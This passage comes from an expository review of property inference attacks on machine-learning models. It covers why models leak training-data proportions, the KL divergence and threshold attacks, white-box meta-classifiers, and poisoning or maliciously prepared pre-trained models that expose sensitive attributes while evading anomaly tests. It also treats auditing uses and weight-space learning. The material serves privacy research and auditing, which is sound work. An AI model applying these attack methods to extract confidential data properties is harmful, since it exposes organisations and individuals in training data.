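A low leakage value may only mean that the attack was weak. Suri and colleagues later tested a new black-box attack on models trained on Texas hospital records. Those models had leaked less than 0.1 records on average under earlier attacks, and they leaked nearly 4 under the new one.

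### Why models leak

Suri and Evans could not explain why the X-ray classifiers leaked so much more than the others. Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, looked for the causes of leakage in general. Their analysis starts from the expected label given the inputs, E[Y|X], which an ideal model would learn.

Sometimes the relationship between inputs and labels differs between the candidate distributions, and then a better model leaks more. Hartmann and colleagues imagine a sports shop that predicts who will buy a surfboard, with the time of year as one input. Customers in the northern hemisphere buy more boards from June to August, and those in the southern hemisphere buy fewer. A perfect model has to learn one pattern or the other, so a competitor who inspects it can tell which hemisphere the customers live in.

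A model can also leak when the relationship between inputs and outputs is the same in both distributions but the model cannot represent it, which machine-learning researchers call a wrong inductive bias. Suppose the true relationship is y = x + 1 and the owner fits a straight line through zero. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x². Training points at x = 1, 2 and 3 give a slope of 20 / 14 ≈ 1.43, and points at x = 2, 4 and 6 give 68 / 56 ≈ 1.21. The slope therefore reveals which set of points the owner used, and collecting more data of the same kind would not remove the difference.

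The remaining cause is that every training set is finite. Even a model with the right design estimates its parameters with some error, and the size of the error depends on the data. If the inputs are twice as spread out, the standard error of a fitted slope is half as large. If the true slope is 1 and the standard error is 0.2 for the narrow source and 0.1 for the wide one, a fitted slope of 1.4 is about 200 times as likely to have come from the narrow source. This kind of leakage fades as the training set grows.

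Hartmann and colleagues checked that real attacks exploit all three causes. They generated artificial data with four inputs, labeled it with a small random network, and attacked the trained models with the set-based method and a black-box one. When the labeling rule differed between the candidate distributions, the attacks did better on models that fitted their data well. When only the inputs differed, the attack that estimated the ratio did better on models that fitted poorly, and it became less accurate as the training sets grew from 512 to 2,048 records. Improving a model can therefore increase one kind of leakage while reducing the others.

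Their analysis also shows that E[Y|X] can differ between the two candidate distributions only if the property is not one of the model's inputs. Sex is an input in the census data, so a woman with a given job and age has the same chance of a high income however many women are in the data. But suppose annotators label an ambiguous expression as a smile for 70% of women and 50% of men, and the picture does not show the person's sex. The expected share of "smiling" labels for that picture is then 56% if 30% of the faces are women's and 60% if half are.

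This may help explain the X-ray results. The classifier predicts age from an X-ray of the hand, and girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the same bone maturity suggests a younger patient in a dataset with more girls. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the smile detectors don't take sex as an input either, and they leaked little.

Suri and colleagues tested whether a model leaks a property more readily when the property is correlated with the model's task. They used their new attack on four pairs of task and property in celebrity portraits.

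| Task | Property | Correlation | Mean distinguishing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | Wavy hair | about 0 | 62.1% |
| Smile | Women | about 0.14 | 85.3% |
| Sex | Young people | about 0.28 | 86.3% |
| Open mouth | High cheekbones | about 0.42 | 76.7% |

Attack accuracy does not rise steadily with correlation. In the X-ray data, swapping task and property, so that the classifier predicted sex and the attacker inferred the share of younger patients, raised the accuracy from 94.5% to 99.8% although the correlation was the same. Suri and colleagues conclude that the risk is substantial whenever the correlation isn't zero, and suggest that an uncorrelated property is of no use to a model. Their own results count against that suggestion, since the set-based attack inferred the share of wavy-haired people with an average accuracy of 86.1%. Four pairs from one data set are too few to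 establish a pattern, but they show that a model's owner can't judge the risk from the correlation alone.

### Whose secret is it?

The measurements don't settle whether the leak harms anyone. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* sees little threat to individuals, based on two categories from research on publishing statistics. Identity disclosure links an anonymous record to a person, and attribute disclosure reveals a confidential fact about a particular person. Learning that a classifier's training data included Google traffic, or that its training images were noisy, is neither. It may embarrass the owner, but it reveals almost nothing about any individual in the data. The paper's wider concern is that European regulators treat releasing a model like releasing its training data, which pushes developers towards protections that make models less accurate.

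The paper allows one exception, in federated learning, where a participant may be a phone that holds only its owner's health measurements. A property of that data set is a fact about the owner.

The exception might extend beyond phones. Hartmann and colleagues define distributional membership inference as an attack to learn whether a certain person contributed to the data, by an attacker who knows only roughly what that person's records would look like. Their example is a database of cancer patients with weight and blood pressure measured on several days. An acquaintance could estimate both from the person's appearance and fitness, and a successful attack would reveal that the person has cancer. Salem and colleagues also classify this as distribution inference, since the attacker is deciding between two sources, one of which includes the person. But Hartmann and colleagues tested the attack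 with only four contributors of 512 records each, so each supplied a quarter of the data, whereas one patient among thousands would change the mixture far less.

The main reply to the paper is that organisations have secrets too. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, report that fear of such leaks discourages many firms from selling their trained models to other firms. Their example is a bank whose model reveals a high rate of loan defaults. Customers might lose trust and withdraw their money, and the bank could fail. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) likewise treats the share of patients with a given disorder in a language model's training data as confidential.

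By the leakage formula, telling a default rate of 3% from one of 6% with 95% accuracy in the hypothetical bank example would require an n_leaked of about 53. An attack with an n_leaked of 1 could be right at most 59% of the time. But the default rate is also the share of one label in the bank's training data, which the output neuron's bias can reveal, as with the share of high earners in the census data. So unless the bank balanced the labels before training, the default rate may be easier to infer than the share of women.

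Property inference can also strengthen attacks on individual records, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*. They first inferred how common an attribute was in the target model's training data, then used the result to choose better examples for training an attribute inference attack on single images. On one image classifier, this raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 89%. They also used the inferred ratio to adjust a membership inference attack, reasoning that a record is more likely to be a member if it shares an attribute with most of the training set. This raised the membership attack's accuracy on the same classifier from 63.1% to 66.9%.

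The larger gain is less impressive than it looks because the original attribute attack, at 50%, had failed completely. Its other scores suggest that it gave the same answer for every image. This happened in three of the nine combinations of model and data set. In the other six, property inference raised the accuracy by about 2 to 8 percentage points. Combining the two attacks therefore gives a real but usually modest advantage, which weakens the claim that a global property has no bearing on individuals.

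### Auditing with the same technique

Researchers and journalists can have a legitimate interest in a company's training data. *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) adapts membership and property inference for those who suspect that a model's training data under-represents a group. One of its examples is a loan-default model trained on data that missed poor neighbourhoods, which in the United States would also leave out many people from racial minorities.

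Outsiders can already test whether a model makes more mistakes for one group, but those mistakes may come from the learning algorithm or the choice of inputs. Evidence that the training data is unbalanced gives the owner a specific problem to fix.

The auditor needs only query access and a reference distribution, such as the national population, that the training data ought to match. The method relies on overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on records like those it trained on. A model trained on too few members of a minority will do worse on that minority than a model trained on balanced data, and better on the majority. Averaged over everyone, the differences nearly cancel, so the auditor compares the groups separately:

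1. Train a shadow model on data from the reference distribution, and train a stand-in for the audited model on more data from the same source.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell the two apart by their accuracy on batches of queries, and measure how much better it works on one group than on the other.
3. Repeat this many times to learn how large a gap arises by chance, and set a threshold.
4. Put the audited model in the stand-in's place and check whether the gap exceeds the threshold.

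In tests with deliberately unbalanced training sets, the audit's AUC-ROC was between 80% and 100%. This is roughly the chance that the audit scores an unbalanced model higher than a balanced one, and random guessing would give 50%. The audit only tests whether the data matches the reference, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the actual proportions. The auditor does have to know the learning algorithm and the size of the training set, although Juarez and colleagues report that the size requirement can be relaxed.

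They also argue that a company can't reliably detect such an audit and change its model's answers in response. But if a defence built into the model kept competitors from learning the proportions in the training data, it would probably make the audit less reliable too.

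## Whether access to the parameters helps the attacker

The audits that Juarez and colleagues designed need only a model's outputs. An attacker who has the parameters can run the model and collect the same outputs, so white-box access can't put them at a disadvantage, but it's less clear how much it helps. In the first systematic tests, the set-based meta-classifier beat simple black-box attacks on most data sets, often by a wide margin. About a year later, a new black-box attack beat the meta-classifier in nine of twelve comparisons.

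### Comparing accuracy on two samples

Suri and Evans introduced two black-box attacks that use only the labels a model returns. In the loss test, the attacker collects labelled records from each candidate distribution, S0 from the first and S1 from the second, and measures the accuracy of the target model M on both samples. The guess is the distribution on which M does better:

b̂ = 1 if acc(M, S0) < acc(M, S1), and 0 otherwise.

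The attacker trains no shadow models and relies on the idea that a model does best on data like its own training data. That idea fails if one sample is simply easier than the other. Suppose smiles are easier to recognise on women's faces, and that smile detectors have these (invented) accuracies:

| Detector's training data | Accuracy on S0 (30% women) | Accuracy on S1 (50% women) |
|---|---|---|
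| 30% women | 88% | 90% |
| 50% women | 86% | 90.5% |

Both kinds of detector do better on S1, so the loss test gives the answer "50%" every time.

The threshold test corrects for this. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each candidate distribution and finds the sample on which the two groups differ most. Here the gap is 2 points on S0 and half a point on S1, so the attacker uses S0. A search then finds the accuracy that best separates the two groups, about 87% in this case. A target model that scores above it probably learned from data with 30% women, and one that scores below it from data with 50%. (The final rule that Suri and Evans print has these two answers the wrong way round, which contradicts their own formula for choosing the threshold.)

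On the census data, the threshold test was about as accurate as the meta-classifier (62.7% against 62.1%) at distinguishing training sets that were 38% women from those that were 65% women, and it used far fewer shadow models. The loss test did no better than chance. On other data, the simple attacks did much worse than the meta-classifier. Against models trained on the citation graph, both simple attacks revealed less than one record's worth of information, while the meta-classifier revealed about 40 records' worth in most comparisons.

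### Comparing predictions record by record

Both tests reduce a model's behaviour on a whole sample to its accuracy. The KL divergence attack, which Suri and colleagues introduced, instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each record. Two models trained on similar data should assign similar probabilities, even to records that both classify correctly.

The attacker trains shadow models on both candidate distributions and sends all of them, and the target M, the same set of records X, half from each distribution. The attacker then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each shadow model N is from the target:

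D(N ‖ M) = average over x in X of Σ N(x)_c · ln( N(x)_c / M(x)_c )

The sum runs over the classes c, and N(x)_c is the probability that N assigns to class c for record x. The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly and grows as they disagree more. The attacker doesn't need the true labels of the records in X.

Next, the attacker pairs a shadow model N from the first distribution with a shadow model P from the second and computes

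λ(M, N, P) = D(N ‖ M) − D(P ‖ M).

A positive λ means the target's predictions are closer to P's. The attacker adds up λ over all such pairs and guesses the second distribution if the total is positive.

For example, suppose X contains two photographs, and the target gives them a 0.80 and a 0.40 probability of showing a smile. The attacker has two shadow models for each distribution:

| Shadow model | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Divergence from the target |
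|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (30% women) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.024 |
| N2 (30% women) | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| P1 (50% women) | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.001 |
| P2 (50% women) | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.015 |

For N1, the first photograph contributes 0.7 · ln(0.7 / 0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.028 and the second 0.020, which average 0.024. The four pairs then give:

- N1 and P1: 0.024 − 0.001 = 0.023
- N1 and P2: 0.024 − 0.015 = 0.009
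- N2 and P1: 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003
- N2 and P2: 0.004 − 0.015 = −0.011

The total is 0.024, so the attacker guesses "50%".

In this form the pairing adds nothing, because the total over all pairs is positive exactly when the first group's average divergence (0.014) exceeds the second group's (0.008). Pairs matter in the version Suri and colleagues used in their experiments, which draws 80% of the pairs at random, normalises the differences and takes a vote across the pairs. In the example, the vote is three to one for "50%" over "30%". Voting limits the influence of an unusual shadow model. With 50 models on each side, any one model belongs to only 50 of the 2,500 possible pairs.

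Suri and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the large number of pairs. That can be only part of the reason, because all the pairs come from the same 100 models and so provide much less evidence than 2,500 independent comparisons would. The detailed comparison of probabilities probably matters at least as much.

### Twelve comparisons

Suri and colleagues tested the attack on twelve combinations of task and property, with no overlap between the attacker's data and the trainer's. The KL divergence attack used 50 shadow models per distribution, and the set-based meta-classifier used 800. For most properties, the attacker had to distinguish a 50% share from each of ten other shares between 0% and 100%. For the citation graph, the attacker had to distinguish an average of 13 links per paper from another average between 9 and 17. The table gives mean distinguishing accuracies. Its third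 column shows the better result from two older black-box attacks, the threshold test and a meta-classifier that uses a model's outputs on randomly chosen queries.

| Model's task | Property | Best older black-box attack | KL divergence attack (black-box) | Set-based meta-classifier (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (census) | Women | 61.3% | **82.5%** | 81.0% |
| Income (census) | White people | 59.4% | **83.7%** | 75.4% |
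| Surgical procedure (hospital) | Women | 51.6% | **82.5%** | 51.3% |
| Surgical procedure (hospital) | White people | 52.4% | **81.6%** | 50.5% |
| Surgical procedure (hospital) | Hispanic people | 50.0% | **82.4%** | 50.1% |
| Open mouth (portraits) | Wavy hair | 52.3% | 62.1% | **86.1%** |
| Smile (portraits) | Women | 60.9% | **85.3%** | 68.4% |
| Sex (portraits) | Young people | 55.5% | **86.3%** | 81.2% |
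| Open mouth (portraits) | High cheekbones | 56.2% | 76.7% | **88.6%** |
| Age (hand X-rays) | Female patients | 77.9% | 94.5% | **95.2%** |
| Sex (hand X-rays) | Younger patients | 78.5% | **99.8%** | 75.2% |
| Paper's subject (citation graph) | Links per paper | 55.4% | **92.6%** | 71.9% |

The KL divergence attack beat the older black-box attacks in every row. The meta-classifier did clearly better than the KL divergence attack on two properties of the portraits, and better by less than a point on one of the X-ray tests. The largest gaps were on the hospital records, where the meta-classifier did no better than guessing and the KL divergence attack was right more than 80% of the time. Suri and colleagues nevertheless describe the hospital models as carrying almost no risk, which is true only of the older attacks.

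### What a black-box win implies about the weights

The weights contain at least as much information as the outputs, because anyone who has the weights can also run the KL divergence attack. If the hospital model's answers reveal the share of women, its weights must contain that information too, and the meta-classifier failed to extract it.

A sensible white-box attacker would try both attacks on spare shadow models and keep the one that works better. Over the twelve rows, the KL divergence attack averages 84.2%, the meta-classifier averages 72.9%, and the better of the two in each row averages 87.2%. With these attacks, access to the parameters raises the average by about three percentage points, nearly all of it from the wavy-hair and cheekbone tests.

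Suri and colleagues attribute the meta-classifier's weakness to having to learn which patterns matter among a huge number of parameters, whereas the KL divergence attack compares predictions directly. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers are the problem. In their experiments, a black-box meta-classifier beat the white-box one on two tasks in which the owner had retrained convolutional layers, and the two did about equally well on a third in which the owner had retrained only a fully connected layer. The table doesn't fit Tian and colleagues' explanation well, because the meta-classifier's two clear wins were against convolutional networks and it failed completely on the hospital models, which were small fully connected networks.

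The wavy-hair result suggests that parameters might reveal properties that barely affect a model's outputs. An open-mouth detector's answers should depend little on hair, and the two attributes are almost uncorrelated in these portraits. The outputs may therefore reveal little about the share of wavy-haired people, while the filters that process the image could still differ with it. But the meta-classifier also did better on high cheekbones, the property most strongly correlated with an open mouth. And when Chase and colleagues added a random yes-or-no attribute to census records, the white-box attack inferred its frequency with only 52% accuracy.

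Researchers have had a similar dispute about membership inference. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) repeats a common view that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the best strategy depends mainly on the model's loss, the penalty for its errors. This view comes from a 2019 theorem, which assumes that the probability of training producing a given set of weights depends only on their training loss.

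*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that this assumption doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. With this method, the probability that a record was in the training data also depends on how the loss changes around the final weights, including its slope and curvature, and an attacker needs the parameters to calculate these. An attack based on this result beat earlier ones in simple settings. The proof concerns single records and relies on approximations, such as a bowl-shaped loss surface near the final weights. No comparable theorem exists for properties of a whole data set, so it is unknown how much more a better white-box attack could extract.

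### Attackers who know less

Many attackers cannot get the parameters. Yang and colleagues report that concern about intellectual property has made firms more careful with architectures and parameters, which makes white-box attacks harder. Some recent work considers only attackers without the parameters, including *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* and, for language models, *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* But the black-box attackers in these experiments usually still know the target's architecture and training method. Suri and colleagues removed some of these advantages one at a time.

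| Attacker | Census, women | Smile detector, women | X-ray sex classifier, younger patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shadow models per distribution | 89.7% | 89.2% | 99.8% |
| 50 shadow models | 82.5% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| 5 shadow models | 73.0% | 73.9% | 97.3% |
| 50 shadow models, labels only | 77.3% | 77.8% | 96.3% |
| 50 shadow models, labels only, ten noisy copies of each query | 80.5% | 79.3% | 97.1% |

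With only five shadow models per distribution, the attack did better on the smile detectors than the meta-classifier did with 800. On the census data, it needed 25 to match the meta-classifier. People without the resources to train hundreds of networks could therefore still use the attack.

Withholding confidence scores weakens the attack but does not stop it. When a service returns only labels, each label amounts to probabilities of 0 and 1, and the divergence formula then involves taking the logarithm of 0 or dividing by 0. Suri and colleagues replaced these probabilities with 0.01 and 0.99. They recovered some of the lost accuracy by submitting ten copies of each record with random noise added and averaging the labels, though this took more queries.

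On the census data, the attack works best when the attacker's models are about as flexible as the owner's. Against a two-layer neural network, two-layer shadow networks gave 82.5% accuracy and three-layer ones 82.7%. Linear models gave only 56.6%, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, gave 69.7%. Guessing the wrong number of layers may therefore barely affect the attack, but guessing the wrong type of model may make it nearly useless. The simpler targets also leaked more, with an average attack accuracy of 87.1% against linear models and random forests and 72.6% against neural networks.

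Experiments on classifiers built on a pre-trained feature extractor usually assume that the attacker uses the same one as the owner. For the share of female patients in the X-ray data, attack accuracy averaged 96.7% when both used the same pre-trained network and 91.2% when the owner trained a whole network from scratch. For the share of women in the smile detector's data, accuracy was 71.0% when only the attacker used a pre-trained network and 85.3% when the attacker trained the same kind of network as the owner.

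Suri and colleagues kept the assumption that the attacker has data from the same source as the owner, and all the accuracies above depend on it. Like Berthold, they think it is often unrealistic.

### Attackers who influence the training

The attackers described so far only examine a finished model. Chase and colleagues consider an attacker who can also add records to the training data, for example as one of several companies that pool their data. The added records link the property to one of the labels. This false link changes the model's answers less when more of the honest records have the property, because those records outweigh the added ones. The answers therefore reveal how common the property is. Chase and colleagues prove that the attack works against any training algorithm that produces a classifier close to the best possible one, as long as the data contains enough borderline cases.

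An attack in which the attacker received only labels was tested on models trained on 1,000 census records and compared with the white-box attack of Ganju and colleagues.

| Choice | White-box, no added records | Black-box, no added records | Black-box, with added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% or 60% women | 96% | 61% | 99% (3% of the data) |
| 10% or 25% Black people | 95% | 55% | 97% (5%) |
| 5% or 15% with a random attribute | 52% | 50% | 100% (5%) |

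Planting between 30 and 50 false records in every thousand, depending on the property, therefore more than made up for the lack of access to the parameters. It also exposed an attribute unrelated to the model's task, which neither kind of passive attack could detect. The attack's accuracy fell from 100% against networks with one hidden layer to 81% against those with five, but recovered to 92% when the largest network had ten times as much training data. Chase and colleagues attribute the decline to deeper networks generalising less well from small data sets.

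The passive white-box attack's 96% is far above the 62% that Suri and Evans measured on a similar choice. Chase and colleagues also kept the attacker's data separate and the training sets equal in size, but they did not equalise the share of high earners, so the meta-classifier may have relied on income.

Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues (2022) made the attack more efficient in *SNAP*. They found that when an attacker adds false records to the training data, the model's confidence scores on records with the property shift predictably. The attacker can therefore use a simple threshold instead of a meta-classifier, with only four shadow models per candidate proportion. When the attacker controlled 3% of the data, the attack distinguished training sets with 30% women from those with 50% with 91% accuracy, compared with 57% for the method of Chase and colleagues, and ran 56.5 times as fast.

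The size of that lead is uncertain. Chase and colleagues reported 99% for their own method at the same 3%, on a choice with an equally wide gap. Chaudhari and colleagues had to re-implement the method, with help from its inventors, and the settings differed. The gain in speed is easier to trust because it follows from the small number of shadow models.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell if a training set contained any members of a small group, such as people born in Germany. Eight false records were enough to raise the attack's accuracy from between 29% and 62% to more than 95%. This brings property inference close to an attack on individuals, because a group can be small enough to identify the people in it.

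An attacker may also supply the model that the owner starts from. Tian and colleagues studied owners who download a pre-trained image model and fine-tune it on 10,000 of their own pictures. The attacker, who has no access to these pictures, prepares the model in advance so that fine-tuning changes certain weights noticeably only if the pictures have the property of interest, such as showing a particular person's face.

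When ten of the 10,000 pictures had the property, the best attacks with ordinary pre-trained models had an AUC below 0.65 (0.5 is guessing). With prepared models the AUC was at least 0.89, and it reached 1.0 when a hundred pictures had the property. Accuracy on the intended task fell by less than one percentage point, so the owner would hardly notice.

In this setting, access to the parameters helps. Simple statistical checks on the prepared weights reached an AUC above 0.9 with 20 relevant pictures, while the black-box meta-classifier needed 50. In most settings, the checks also beat the set-based meta-classifier, which has to find the relevant weights by itself. An attacker who knows which weights to examine can therefore learn more from them than from the outputs.

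Owners could easily detect the original preparation, because the model's internal values were exactly zero for most pictures. Tian and colleagues then designed a version that was harder to detect. Standard anomaly tests found fewer than 10% of the relevant pictures in almost all settings, but this version needed more of those pictures than the original. For smile detectors, it needed more than a hundred to raise the AUC from below 0.6 to above 0.78.

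## Reading properties of the model itself from its weights

Most of the attackers compared so far knew the target's architecture and training method in advance, and on the census data the wrong type of shadow model made the KL divergence attack nearly useless. An attacker who lacks this knowledge can try to infer it with the same shadow-model method, labelling each shadow model with its training algorithm, for example, instead of a property of its training data such as "50% women".

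### Settings from outputs alone

Oh and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits, using only the models' answers to queries. They trained 10,000 networks with randomly chosen settings, discarded those below 98% accuracy, and combined some of the rest into ensembles. They then trained the meta-classifier on 5,000 of these models and used it to predict twelve attributes of 1,000 others. Eight attributes concerned the architecture, two the training algorithm and two the training data. Each prediction used 100 queries.

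| What the attacker receives for each query | Average accuracy over the twelve attributes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 34.9% |
| The most likely digit | 39.5% |
| The least likely digit | 54.4% |
| All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| The probability of every digit | 73.4% |
| The probability of every digit, for optimised query images | 80.1% |

The least likely digit was more informative than the most likely one, presumably because the networks were all so accurate that their first choices hardly differed. In the first version of the paper, *Whitening Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues reported 54.4% for the most likely digit and concluded that single labels leak a great deal, but the later version gives that figure for the least likely digit. A service that returns only its top answer therefore reveals little about its architecture through ordinary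 queries.

For the last row, the researchers adjusted the pixels of the query images together with the meta-classifier, so that the answers would separate the kinds of model. The meta-classifier then detected max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch, 99.5% of the time. It identified the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, 79.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. It was least accurate at telling whether the target was an ensemble (60.2%, against 50% for guessing) and at identifying the batch size (54.3%, against 33.3%).

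It also identified, with 95.6% accuracy, which of seven portions of the digit collection a network had trained on. That result depends on the attacker's models having trained on exactly the same seven portions. *DREAM* (2024) criticises the assumption that the attacker has the target's training data, and presents an attack that needs only data with some of the same labels.

Oh and colleagues also tested targets whose settings did not appear among the attacker's models. They rescaled the average accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and the ordinary test scored 100. When the attacker's models had two or three convolutional layers and the targets had four, the score was 92.1. It fell to 80.7 when the targets also had more fully connected layers than any of the attacker's models, and it was 70.1 with an unfamiliar optimiser and batch size. All the targets were still small digit classifiers with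 the same basic design.

### Reading the weights of thousands of small networks

In 2020, two groups tried to infer such properties from the weights. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 convolutional networks on five image collections, varying the optimiser, the starting weights, the architecture and other settings. They saved each network's weights at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. Their meta-classifier treated a network's parameters as one long signal and slid small filters along it.

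One version took as input all 92,868 parameters of networks that shared an architecture. It predicted five of the six settings tested, including the data set, with fairly high accuracy, and failed only on batch size. Another version took any 5,000 consecutive parameters, about 5% of an average network, so it could handle networks of different sizes. It still recovered a good deal about the training setup.

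A much simpler method, a linear classifier that used summary statistics of each layer, predicted the data set, the optimiser and the activation function nearly as well as the first version. Its coefficients show that it identified the optimiser mainly from the biases of the convolutional layers, and the data set mainly from how sharply the weights change within the first layer's filters, which extract edges from the images.

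Eilertsen and colleagues concluded that the starting weights, activation function and optimiser are generally easier to recognise than the data set. If changing the optimiser alters the weights more than switching to a different image collection does, it could easily hide the much smaller effect that a property inference attack must detect, such as a change from 30% to 50% women in the training data. An attacker whose shadow models use the wrong optimiser may therefore mistake differences caused by the optimiser for differences in the training data.

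Recognising a data set also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In *MLDS* (2021), a small neural network given flat lists of weights identified the right data set 99% to 100% of the time with five candidates, but only 46% of the time with 100, where guessing would give 1%.

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, tried to predict a network's accuracy without running it. They trained about 30,000 small convolutional networks on each of four image datasets, varying the training settings but keeping the same 4,970-parameter architecture. For each of the four layers, they computed the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases. A set of decision trees then predicted accuracy from these 56 numbers.

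They measured the accuracy of the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Predictions from the 56 statistics had an R² between 0.984 and 0.993, depending on the image collection. Predictions from a flat list of all 4,970 parameters had an R² of 0.970 to 0.989, and predictions from the training settings alone had 0.918 to 0.935. The statistics have the advantage of being few and not depending on the order of the neurons.

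Part of this success comes from identifying networks that had learned nothing, which is easy. Many of the networks were right about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Among networks trained on one dataset with two common optimisers, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the others.

### Moving to other data and architectures

Unterthiner and colleagues then applied their predictors, unchanged, to networks trained on a different image collection. They scored the results with Kendall's τ, which compares networks in pairs. Without ties, a τ of 1 means that the predictions put every pair in the right order, 0.6 means 80% of pairs, and 0 means half. Each predictor had a τ between 0.85 and 0.93 for networks trained on the same collection as those it had learned from, and between 0.60 and 0.80 for networks trained on the other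 collections. The predicted accuracies were often far off, because some collections are harder than others, but the ranking was still useful.

Predictions were less accurate after a larger change of architecture. The researchers applied a predictor trained on the small networks to 216 much larger ones with 32 layers, using only the statistics of the last layer. The τ for test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 or 0.32, depending on the width of the network, so the predictor ranked between 64% and 80% of pairs correctly.

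### Layers that move with the neurons

Summary statistics don't depend on the order of neurons, but they also don't record which weights belong to the same neuron. The set-based meta-classifier of 2018 keeps each neuron's weights together, but it is fully invariant to neuron order only in the first layer. Researchers later built networks that keep all the connections and still handle every reordering correctly. Their work is part of a field that *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) defines as treating a model's parameters as objects to learn from.

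Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, derived every linear layer that is equivariant to the order of hidden neurons. A layer is equivariant if reordering the input network's neurons reorders the layer's output in the same way and changes nothing else. A stack of these layers followed by an invariant step, such as a sum, gives the same answer for every neuron order.

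Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, arrived at an equivalent design and also a more compact one. Let W⁽ⁱ⁾(j, k) be the weight in layer i on the connection from neuron k of the previous layer to neuron j, and let a star mean the sum over that position. Leaving out biases, the compact layer replaces each weight with

a₁W⁽¹⁾(⋆, ⋆) + … + a_L W⁽ᴸ⁾(⋆, ⋆) + b W⁽ⁱ⁾(⋆, k) + b′ W⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾(k, ⋆) + c W⁽ⁱ⁾(j, ⋆) + c′ W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾(⋆, j) + d W⁽ⁱ⁾(j, k).

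The first group of terms contains the sum of the weights in each of the L layers. The b terms contain the sums of neuron k's outgoing and incoming weights, and the c terms contain the same sums for neuron j. The last term is the old weight. Training sets the coefficients, which can differ between layers but not between neurons.

In the small network used earlier, the hidden neurons A, B and C have incoming weights that add up to 3, 2.9 and 0, and outgoing weights of 2, −1 and 3. The first layer's weights total 5.9 and the second layer's total 4. If every coefficient is 1, A's outgoing weight becomes 5.9 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 20.9, with no c′ term because there is no third layer. B's becomes 14.8 and C's 19.9.

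If neurons A and B change places, their values move with them, giving 14.8, 20.9 and 19.9, and the sum is still 55.6. The same swap changed the 2018-style meta-classifier's prediction from "half" to "30%".

Sharing the coefficients also makes the layer small. Berthold's target networks have 16,944 weights, excluding biases. An unrestricted linear layer that maps these weights to the same number of new values would need 16,944², or about 287 million, coefficients, while the compact layer needs 34.

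The compact layer also treats the order of inputs and outputs as arbitrary, which is wrong for most networks. Zhou and colleagues either attach position codes to the inputs and outputs or use the larger design, which respects their fixed order. They tested both designs on two of Unterthiner and colleagues' collections. For networks trained on pictures of house numbers, the larger design had a τ of 0.931, the compact one 0.856 and the summary statistics 0.843. For the other collection, the scores were 0.934, 0.922 and 0.915, so the statistics already captured much of the signal there.

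### Graphs for mixed architectures

These layers are designed for one architecture at a time, and the first versions couldn't process attention layers or networks of varying sizes. Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, avoided the problem by converting each network into a graph and using message passing. Besides updating each neuron from its neighbours, they update each connection:

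e(i, j) ← F(v(i), v(j), e(i, j)).

Here e(i, j) is the list of numbers attached to the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and it starts out as the connection's weight. The lists v(i) and v(j) are attached to the two neurons, and F is a small neural network that all connections share. The graph has at most one edge per parameter. A convolutional filter with four weights adds four edges, even though the network applies those weights at hundreds of positions in an image.

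Lim and colleagues trained about 30,000 image classifiers of five types, with 970 to 87,658 parameters, and predicted their accuracy. They compared the graph method with Eilertsen and colleagues' flat-list classifier and with a method that treats all parameters as one unordered set.

| Networks available for training | Graph (τ) | Flat list (τ) | Unordered parameters (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.559 |
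| 1,500 | 0.828 | 0.758 | 0.290 |
| Narrow networks only, tested on wider ones | 0.780 | 0.566 | 0.380 |

With 15,000 examples the flat list did nearly as well as the graph, so a classifier can learn to handle neuron order if it has enough data. The graph's lead grew with fewer examples, especially on wider networks. Property inference attackers usually have only one or two thousand shadow models, so they should benefit from a graph, which accounts for neuron order without having to learn it. But Lim and colleagues, like Navon's and Zhou's groups, didn't test property ratios, which probably affect the weights more subtly than accuracy does.

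### Probing a network with learned inputs

The optimised query images of Oh and colleagues suggest a way round the problem of neuron order, which doesn't affect a network's outputs. Instead of reading a network f, a researcher can run it on k chosen inputs, called probes, and train a classifier C on the responses:

ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ)).

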